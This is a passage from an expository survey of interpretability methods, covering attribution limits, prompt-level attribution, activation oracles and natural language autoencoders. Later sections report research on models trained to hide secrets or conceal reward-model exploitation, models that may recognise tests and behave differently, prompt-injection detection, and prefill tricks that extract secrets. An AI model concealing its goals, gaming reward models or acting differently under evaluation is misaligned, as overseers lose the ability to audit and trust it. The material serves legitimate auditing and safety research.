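Models A and B both have a score of 0, but the applicant should ask for more money under A and less under B. A reader might also take that score to mean that the amount doesn't matter, which is false for both models. Models A and C behave identically near $5,000 but have different scores, because they differ at $10,000.

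The proof generalizes this. Choose any behaviour near the input and any attribution score. We can keep the behaviour and adjust the model's output farther away until the average output on the baseline produces the chosen score. For any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, there are therefore two models that have these behaviours and the same score. A user who sees only the score has to give the same answer for both. In the terms of the theorem,

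sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Each is calculated for the model on which the method does worst. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit.

SHAP may still be useful for some trained networks, but the theorem means that its scores come with no guarantee unless we know something more about the model. If we know that the model is linear, for example, the scores do reveal its behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues also showed that failures can be common. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution score gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

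They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. In nearly all of these tests, SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing. The tabular tests used KernelSHAP, so the weakness isn't limited to methods that use gradients. LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel.

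Slack and colleagues also built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hid the deciding feature. *Metabolic Saliency as KL-Divergence Estimator* cites this result when discussing the limits of both methods.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a different limit, and a proof checker has verified it. When features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once, where complete now means that it orders every pair of features. Suppose training a hospital classifier twice produces one network that relies more on the shadow and another that relies more on the letter. A stable ranking must be the same for both networks, so it is wrong about one of them unless it leaves the two clues unordered.

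### Asking the network directly

The impossibility theorem applies to people who see only the attribution scores. Anyone who can run the network can change the feature and look at the output. For the loan applicant, running it at $4,000 and again at $6,000 is enough to tell model A from model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs it takes to discover whether a network is sensitive to a feature. Their test tries n random changes of at most δ and reports that the network is sensitive if any of them moves the output by more than a threshold. It never raises a false alarm for a network whose output doesn't change at all. For a network whose output can change by at least ε, the chance of detecting this is at least

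1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

L limits how fast the network's output can change. Without this limit, the network could respond to one exact value that no random trial would hit. If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance of detection.

The number of runs grows exponentially when several features have to change together. Reaching a detection rate of over 90% for ten pixels that might contain a watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs, with similar limits. That is feasible for one suspected watermark but not for every region of an X-ray. A heatmap can still help in choosing which region to test, as it did for the letter "R".

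## How are input changes used to explain large language models?

The observer approach also works on large language models, but the input may be a prompt with hundreds of sentences, and the output is text instead of a single score. Suppose someone pastes in several news articles, asks a question and wants to know which sentences led to the answer. Deleting a sentence and asking again may change the wording of the answer, but asking again with the same prompt may change it too, because language models usually pick each word partly at random.

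*llmSHAP* (2025) describes two ways to handle this noise when calculating Shapley values. The first stores the model's output for each combination of features and reuses it. The resulting scores have all the properties that Shapley values should have, although each stored output is still a single random draw. The second runs the model repeatedly on each combination and averages the results, which takes more computation.

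Many methods keep the original answer fixed, instead of sampling new ones, and calculate how probable it is under the altered prompt. They multiply the probabilities of its words, each given the prompt and the answer so far. Long answers have low probabilities even when the model is confident. If each of 20 words has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.12. Researchers therefore usually compare logarithms or logits.

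The features can be words, sentences or whole documents. Text is easier to delete than part of an image, but deletion can change the meaning of what remains. If a prompt says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

### ContextCite

That example comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, who wanted to find the parts of a prompt that caused a statement, including parts that the model had misread. Their method has five steps:

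1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability one half and delete the others.
3. Calculate the probability of the original answer and convert it to a logit.
4. Repeat this with new random deletions, for example 32 times in total.
5. Fit a linear surrogate to the results and use its weights as attribution scores.

The fit minimizes

Σ (logit − b − Σ wᵢvᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

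where vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if not, wᵢ is its weight and b is the intercept. The last term penalizes weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This is essentially LIME without the proximity weights. KernelSHAP's weights identified less influential sources, especially when there were few deletions.

In one example, 32 deletions were enough to estimate the weights of 98 sentences, fewer than would normally be needed, because only two of the sentences had much effect on the answer. If k of d sources matter, the number of deletions needed grows roughly as k × log d, so adding irrelevant text increases it only slightly.

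Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests of faithfulness. One deletes the k highest-scoring sources and measures how far the logarithm of the answer's probability falls. A drop of 2.2, for example, means the answer has become nine times less probable. The other deletes new random sets of sources, adds up the scores of the sources left after each deletion, and calculates the rank correlation between these totals and the answer's actual probability.

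On question answering and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one source at a time. It also beat the other methods tested on Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. When each source was a single word, it predicted the effects of new deletions less accurately, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

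ContextCite was also tested on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document the model will read. This resembles the experiments with planted shortcuts, since a successful attack means the model used the planted text. ContextCite ranked that text first in 90 of 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B. On a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks optimized by an algorithm.

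ContextCite's attribution may have been correct in one of the cases counted as failures. Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text.

### Two sentences with the same fact

Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "The meeting is on Tuesday", "We meet on Tuesday" and "Lunch is provided", and the question is what day the meeting is. The model answers "Tuesday" with a probability of 0.9 if the prompt includes at least one of the first two sentences, and 0.1 otherwise. This repeats the X-ray example with two clues, but on the logit scale. With all eight combinations of sentences and no penalty, ContextCite's fit gives each Tuesday sentence a score of 2.2 and the lunch sentence 0.

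| Tuesday sentences kept | Actual probability | Actual logit | Predicted logit | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.96 |
| one | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| neither | 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 | 0.25 |

As with the X-ray, the scores identify the right features but wrongly imply that deleting one of them makes a difference. This error barely affects the result of the second test, where the rank correlation over the eight combinations is still 0.82. In the first test, deleting the top sentence causes no drop, and deleting the top two causes a drop of 2.2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected repeated information to cause such problems and suggested checking the surrogate on a few deletions not used to fit it.

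Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) want to prevent a repeated claim from looking like several independent sources. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* scores each part of a prompt by how much information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. The method is called RISE but is unrelated to the image method of that name. In their example, two people give the same directions, and they would credit the first and not the second. Their formula can't do this because it gives each of two exact duplicates a score of zero.

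A low score can also mean that the model learned the fact in training. When Llama-3-8B correctly named the party of the Australian politician Robert Askin, ContextCite's highest score for any sentence in the article was only 0.04. The article may have mentioned the party in many places, or the model may have learned it in training. If the answer stayed probable when the model was run without the article, that would suggest the second explanation.

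Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared models before and after further training on some of the relevant knowledge. ContextCite and three other methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43 for Llama 3 8B, where 1 means that the ranking of the passages stayed the same. Trinh and colleagues consider these changes in ranking unfaithful, because a passage supports the answer whether or not the model has already learned its content.

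But if the model no longer needs a passage, a lower score describes the model correctly. A reader may still take the low score to mean that the passage is irrelevant and discard evidence that supports the answer. Deletion tests can't reveal this problem because they also measure only whether the model needs the text.

### Finding the combinations that matter

In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are positive only together. Methods that score single words give each of them a positive score, which hides the double negative. Scoring every combination is impractical, because 100 features can form about 79 million combinations of up to five.

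Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, make use of the fact that few of these combinations have much effect. They write the model's output as

f(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S∩T|

where S is the set of features present, the sum runs over every possible set T, and |S∩T| is the number of features in T that are present. Each F(T) measures the effect of one combination. In the meeting example, only four of the eight values are not zero: 1.1 for the empty set, and −1.1 for each Tuesday sentence and for the pair. The lunch sentence appears in none of them.

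SPEX finds the large values without trying every combination of features. It chooses which features to mask using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. An algorithm then treats the changes in the model's output as the signal and decodes which features belong to each important combination.

With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, SPEX needs about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log n runs for n features. That is roughly 20,000 runs for 100 features and only 50% more for 1,000. On new random masks, SPEX reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score features separately.

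Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found that the combination of those two words with "pulling" and "lever" contributed to it. They suggest that the model may have been fitted too closely to the original puzzle. Rewording the question could test this plausible guess.

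*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using the fact that when a large combination matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. In the meeting example, the pair has a large value and so does each sentence in it. Decision trees are good at learning this structure, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the outputs for random masks and extracts the combinations from them. About 200 values were enough to describe the outputs in two of the tasks.

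On inputs with 60 to 512 features, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than a sparse linear surrogate like ContextCite's. As the number of runs grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear surrogate had stopped. SHAP's scores predicted the outputs less accurately than guessing the average every time.

The time saving is smaller than the saving in runs, at about threefold on a small text classifier and fivefold on a model that matches images to captions. ProxySPEX may also miss combinations whose smaller parts have no effect. A list of 200 combinations is much harder to read than a short list of sentences.

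### What long prompts cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as generating the original answer. The runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs serve every sentence of the answer. But *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that each surrogate applies to only one example.

Deleting each part of a prompt in turn takes as many runs of the model as there are parts. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that fewer runs can be enough. Their method estimates the effects of all single deletions with an error of about ε, using a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, however long the prompt is. Halving the error therefore slightly more than doubles the runs. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access can achieve this error with substantially fewer runs.

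The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly as one gradually reduces the model's attention to parts of the prompt. The method also needs gradients, so it doesn't work on models available only through a company's website, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. Liaw and colleagues tested it on a model with one billion parameters. Like occlusion, the method would give both Tuesday sentences a score of zero.

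Running the experiments on a smaller model takes less computation, but the results may not hold for the larger one. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses a small model to discard unpromising sources, which makes the explanation faster but less faithful. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts of an agent's instructions and found that the interference between the parts reversed between models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

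### Replacing steps in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each sentence becomes input for the next. Deleting one sentence from the finished text reveals little about its influence if later sentences contain its conclusions. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore had a model rewrite the text from each sentence onwards 100 times.

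They compared the answers when the model kept the sentence with those when it wrote something different in meaning:

importance = KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they differ.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, sentences with calculations mattered most, but when the model could continue reasoning, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more.

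One of the problems, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows how this can happen. The model first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, but the right answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. Suppose the model later writes that it will convert the number to decimal as a check. The arithmetic that follows may be necessary for reaching 19, but the model will almost always do it once it has made this plan.

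The experiment used one model with 14 billion parameters and 20 pieces of reasoning on ten mathematics problems. The model solved each problem between 25% and 75% of the time, so the results may not hold for easy questions. The pieces of reasoning averaged 144 sentences, so a typical one requires about 14,400 continuations, or 100 for each sentence. If each continuation rewrites half of the text on average, explaining a single answer takes around 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

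Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results agreed with those from rewriting in 19 of the 20 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. They consider this correlation substantial because the rewriting results are noisy and include indirect effects, but the two methods often disagree about which sentences depend on which.

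A sentence can also look unimportant when removed because the model soon writes the same idea again. *Thought Branches* (2025) counts how many times researchers must intervene to keep an idea from returning, and measures the idea's importance by comparing answers when it appears nowhere in the text.

### Agents that act on what they read

Agents are language models that act in several steps, such as searching the web or running programs. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's history into user messages, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories, which can serve as features. Explaining agents through input changes is difficult because changing one step can change everything after it.

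*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web agent had chosen from its list of options and ran the agent again. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached scored 0.52 for word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes it hard to attribute a difference in the final result to the removed action alone.

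*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removing a step because this puts the agent in a situation unlike its normal ones. Its main method is to have the agent choose the step again under its usual rules. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, changes a step, runs the agent forward many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. If an agent wrongly issues a refund, the agent usually decided to do so at an earlier step. Language models that only read the record of a failed run identify the responsible step about 14% of the time.

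Training a model to predict the effects of changes can avoid some of these reruns. *TRACER* (2026) predicts how an agent's later costs would change if it kept all of a tool's output instead of a shortened version. The test replayed held-out runs from saved points with and without the change. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.66, and 84% of the predictions had the right direction. This is good evidence that the predictions are useful for deciding what to keep, though individual predictions can be far from the measured effect.

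Most of the experiments on prompts and written reasoning used models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. These experiments give little evidence of how many runs the strongest current models would need, or how well a simple surrogate would predict those models' answers.

### What the outputs leave open

Even unlimited runs would leave some questions about the computation unanswered. In the meeting example, the model might read the first Tuesday sentence and ignore the second, do the reverse, or combine them. If it uses the remaining Tuesday sentence whenever the other is missing, all three mechanisms give the same eight outputs. Changing one sentence to "Thursday" would show which one the model follows when they conflict, but not which one it uses when they agree.

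The same problem arises when a model could answer either from memory or from the prompt. Deleting the relevant passage leaves the answer unchanged even if the model had used it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell from activations which source a model was using. When either source was enough, the probes attributed 87.1% of the answers to the prompt. They became less accurate when the right answer appeared in an unrelated passage, so they may partly respond to matching words.

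Researchers can also apply perturbation inside the model. Butler and colleagues switched off random groups of 96 attention heads in three layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Collecting 5,000 measurements took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. The results showed which heads the model needed to answer history questions, but not what information those heads carried.

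## How can one language model describe another's activations in words?

An explanation net that outputs text can describe the information in a language model's activations. The XNN reduced an activation to five numbers, and a person had to study heatmaps to name them. In more recent explanation nets, a language model takes the activation as input and writes the description.

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer then computes a new list of the same length for every token. Engineers can therefore take one of these lists, called an activation, from the target model and insert it into another model where the list for a word would normally go.

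### Asking questions about an activation

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. It learned from activations paired with questions and answers, much as systems that answer questions about pictures learn from images. Nobody can label an activation by looking at it, so Pan and colleagues gave the target model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. They collected activations from the conversation and asked about the assistant's tone or character. The instruction supplies the right answer, even if the activations come from a later part of the conversation.

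Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on more varied data, so that they could answer many kinds of questions. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the target model with a small set of added weights, the only ones that training changes. Using it takes four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and save the activations from one layer, for example halfway through the model.
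2. Write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer's number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle, and after its second layer add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

The formula for the third step is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the target model's activation, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If h has a length of 10 and v has a length of 50, v shrinks to a fifth of its size before the addition. The oracle therefore receives only the direction of v. Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this at the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

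Their training data contained a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | predict the text just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives |
| Classification | 336,000 | answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true |
| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | answer LatentQA's questions about the assistant's instructions |

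Context prediction needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the answer. It also made the oracles better at other tasks. Oracles trained on 400,000 examples that included context prediction did better on most tests than oracles trained on the same number of examples from only the other two kinds. Training takes fairly little compute, about 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters.

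### Models trained to keep a secret

To test an oracle, researchers need a target model containing information that they already know but that the model's output doesn't reveal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three types of these models for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing the instruction. The third gives answers that fit the user's gender, but writes that it doesn't know the gender.

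Karvonen and colleagues asked these models for their secrets, saved the activations while the models refused, and asked the oracle one direct question. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. That method was based on the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a middle-layer activation to see which words score highest. On the hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. On the user's gender, where guessing would give 50%, the oracle was right about 97% of the time. The oracle had not been trained on activations from retrained models like these.

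Methods that use only a model's outputs can match or beat methods that read its activations. Cywiński and colleagues could often get a model to reveal a secret it was trained to keep by writing the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret is", and letting the model finish it. A variant has the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. These tricks worked best in all three of their settings, ahead of every method they tested that read the model's internals. The oracle matched or beat the best of these tricks on two of the three tests and did worse on the other.

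In an informal test, Karvonen and colleagues also used an oracle to look for invented details in a model's description of a film. The oracle flagged three statements, including two of the description's three errors. Asking the model itself whether its statements were accurate worked about as well.

The 21% also depends on choices that an auditor would find hard to make. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's data improved from 4.4% to 21.6% on the secret words when it received the activation just before the model's reply instead of those from the whole text. For the other secrets, the whole text worked better. Karvonen and colleagues could compare these options because they knew the secrets, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know.

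Oracles can also describe the difference between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues retrained models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They then ran each model and its original version on a harmless request for a joke, and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. An automated auditor that read the oracle's answers could usually identify the topic of the retraining. The auditor did about as well with the oracle as with an earlier method designed for such differences, and slightly better than an auditor that could only talk to the models.

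An oracle tends to give an answer even if the activation doesn't contain one, because its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty. LatentQA's questions may have made this worse. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that they often concern details of a long prompt that are hard to recover from an activation, so training can reward guessing. The paper instead splits a model's written reasoning in two and uses questions about the second part, keeping only those an oracle could plausibly answer from the first part's activations. Replacing LatentQA's data with these questions improved results across the paper's tests.

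### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

An oracle may also guess its answer from the question, for example by saying "yes" when asked whether the target model represents the user as Russian. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this because it describes an activation without being asked a question. It also trains without anyone supplying correct answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

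An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to produce the original activation. It keeps the target model's layers only up to the one that the activation came from. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss:

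L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to a length of 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always produced this average would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from always producing the average.

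Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin training with a warm start, because a plain copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense about it. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

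After the warm start, the two models train together without summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the correct activation is known. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because the loss can't be used directly to adjust the words it chose. In the NLAs for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor reconstructs the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions with smaller errors more likely. For the Claude models, this raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

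Nothing in the loss requires readable text, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, much as L2X's selector conveyed a digit through its choice of pixels. In early experiments without a warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's initial writing style make this less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

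NLAs take a lot of computation to train and use. The reinforcement learning for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation from one layer for a 10,000-token conversation means generating about five million tokens.

### English questions with Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian when the prompt mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" doesn't seem to have caused this, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed it to "champagne".

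They then counted references to languages in the descriptions for five such conversations, with answers in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, references to the language of the answer appeared well before the model switched to it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not just producing them at random.

The descriptions suggested that the model was treating these users as non-native English speakers whose "real" language was something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. A model trained on such examples could learn to detect faint signs of the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

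This is good evidence that the descriptions were useful, because they led to a specific prediction about data that the NLA hadn't described. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would better test whether those examples caused the problem.

### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much NLAs help in an investigation using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training documents described a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. According to this study, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as one for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide its reasons.

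An automated auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 talked to the model, used the tools it had and wrote a report. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just notice the chocolate.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors who had no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA. Without one, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the model's internals. One of those tools was a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a small number of learned features. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for errors in reward models. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits, then found an NLA description that connected the habit to known reward model biases.

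NLAs also helped auditors who could search all of the training data. But when auditors could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the fictional study, they often found the study quickly and the NLA made no difference. NLAs mainly helped auditors connect the odd habits to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

A success rate of 12% to 15% is a large improvement, but most audits still failed. If the runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, ten runs would have a 75% chance of including at least one success, but the auditor would still need to recognise which report was right.

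The test also had two advantages that a real audit may lack. First, the NLA used activations from a layer where earlier research had already located a feature for reward model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Second, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study. Its explanations might therefore mention the study even if the activation contained little about it. This hardly matters to an auditor, since information from either the weights or the activation would reveal what the model had learned, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a particular activation contains.

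### Looking for signs that a model recognises a test

Anthropic has used NLAs in safety audits of models before their release, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. These audits could be misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions showed signs that it recognised the test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had allowed training on their data.

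These percentages depend on how many tokens the NLA describes in each conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 50 random tokens per conversation and counted a conversation as positive if any description referred to a test. Describing more tokens would raise the percentages, so they recommend using the percentages only for comparisons. The method also flagged two of 50 real programming sessions, both about designing tests. A description can mention tests because they are the topic, even if the model doesn't treat its own situation as a test.

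*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It compares the oracle's logits for the two words and reverses their order in the question, in case the oracle is biased towards the last option. Open-ended questions can be less useful for this kind of work. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

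### Newer ways to read activations

Several systems from the second half of 2026 change what the describing model receives. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to differences between activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder's features from their directions alone, whereas people or language models usually name such features from texts that activate them.

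The describing model can be a different model from the target. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to describe an activation's content without being given a question. Its 4-billion-parameter version described larger models' activations better than verbalizers matched to those models did.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) limits the description of an activation to a ranked list of short phrases. Its method, Concept Lens, first uses a technique related to the logit lens to find likely first words, such as "black". The language model then proposes ways to complete them, such as "black hole", and Concept Lens ranks each phrase by how well its representation matches the activation.

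Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 sentences that require an unstated intermediate idea, using five models. The right phrase was among the top ten results for 36.6% or 54.5% of the sentences, depending on which lens supplied the first words. An earlier method with a fixed list of concepts achieved 21.7%. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of the sentences, so the method fails mainly because the right phrase is missing from its candidates.

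*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role called the observer. Despite the name, this isn't the observer approach, since nobody changes the input. The role shares the assistant's weights and has access to the whole conversation instead of a few saved activations. Its training rewards answers that agree with what the assistant does.

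The table shows average scores on tests for behaviours such as lying, cheating on programming tasks and giving in to a user's opinion. The score is the chance that a method ranks a case with the behaviour above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate observer role | 0.907 |
| Another model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
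| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

A model that only read the conversation did better than the activation oracle, so access to activations does not by itself make a method better. Sharing the assistant's weights does seem to help an observer, since two larger models trained on the same questions and answers without those weights scored only 0.684 and 0.647. However, these tests measure whether a method detects a behaviour, not whether it can explain how the behaviour came about.

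### What an activation contains and what the network does with it

A written description can include information that a list of influential inputs can't. ContextCite ranks the sentences in a prompt, so it can't reveal a secret word that is stored only in the model's weights. In the language-switching case, a ranking might have shown which phrases made a Russian answer more likely, but not that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

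However, even a perfect description of an activation doesn't show what the network does with the information in it. Finding that out takes a further experiment, as it does with a probe. If a verbalizer correctly described a layer of the toy X-ray classifier as "a shadow on the lung and a letter in the corner", the network might still use only one of the two.

An NLA isn't trained to make this distinction. The XNN had to match the target network's score and reconstruct part of the activation, but an NLA only has to reconstruct the activation. Its training therefore rewards describing whatever changes the activation most, whether or not the answer depends on it. With an FVE of 0.7, the unexplained 30% of the variance could also include a small detail that determines the answer.

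In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a related objection. They imagine a description of an activation that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, the NLA would do just as well without the claim about the model's decision. Training favours such a claim only if its wording improves the reconstruction, whether or not the claim is true.

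Another method can supply the missing part, as in one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and was relying on that answer. The researchers then traced how features inside the model influenced its reply. Both numbers influenced the reply, but the model's own answer had more influence.

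The most direct test is to change the contents of an activation. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their standard, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A description that mentioned Texas would already have been correct, but only the changed answer showed that the model used Texas to find the capital.

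## Are the written descriptions of activations true of the network?

One way to test a description from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is to edit it and use the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

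The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor produced one activation from the original text and one from the edited text, and they added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here h is the model's activation, Δ is the difference between the two reconstructions, and α sets the strength of the change. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

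This worked in about half of the attempts, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so some of the failures may come from reading the wrong layer.

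The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the activation's description made the model choose odd numbers more often than a random change to the activation did. But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and on sampling settings, and it did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

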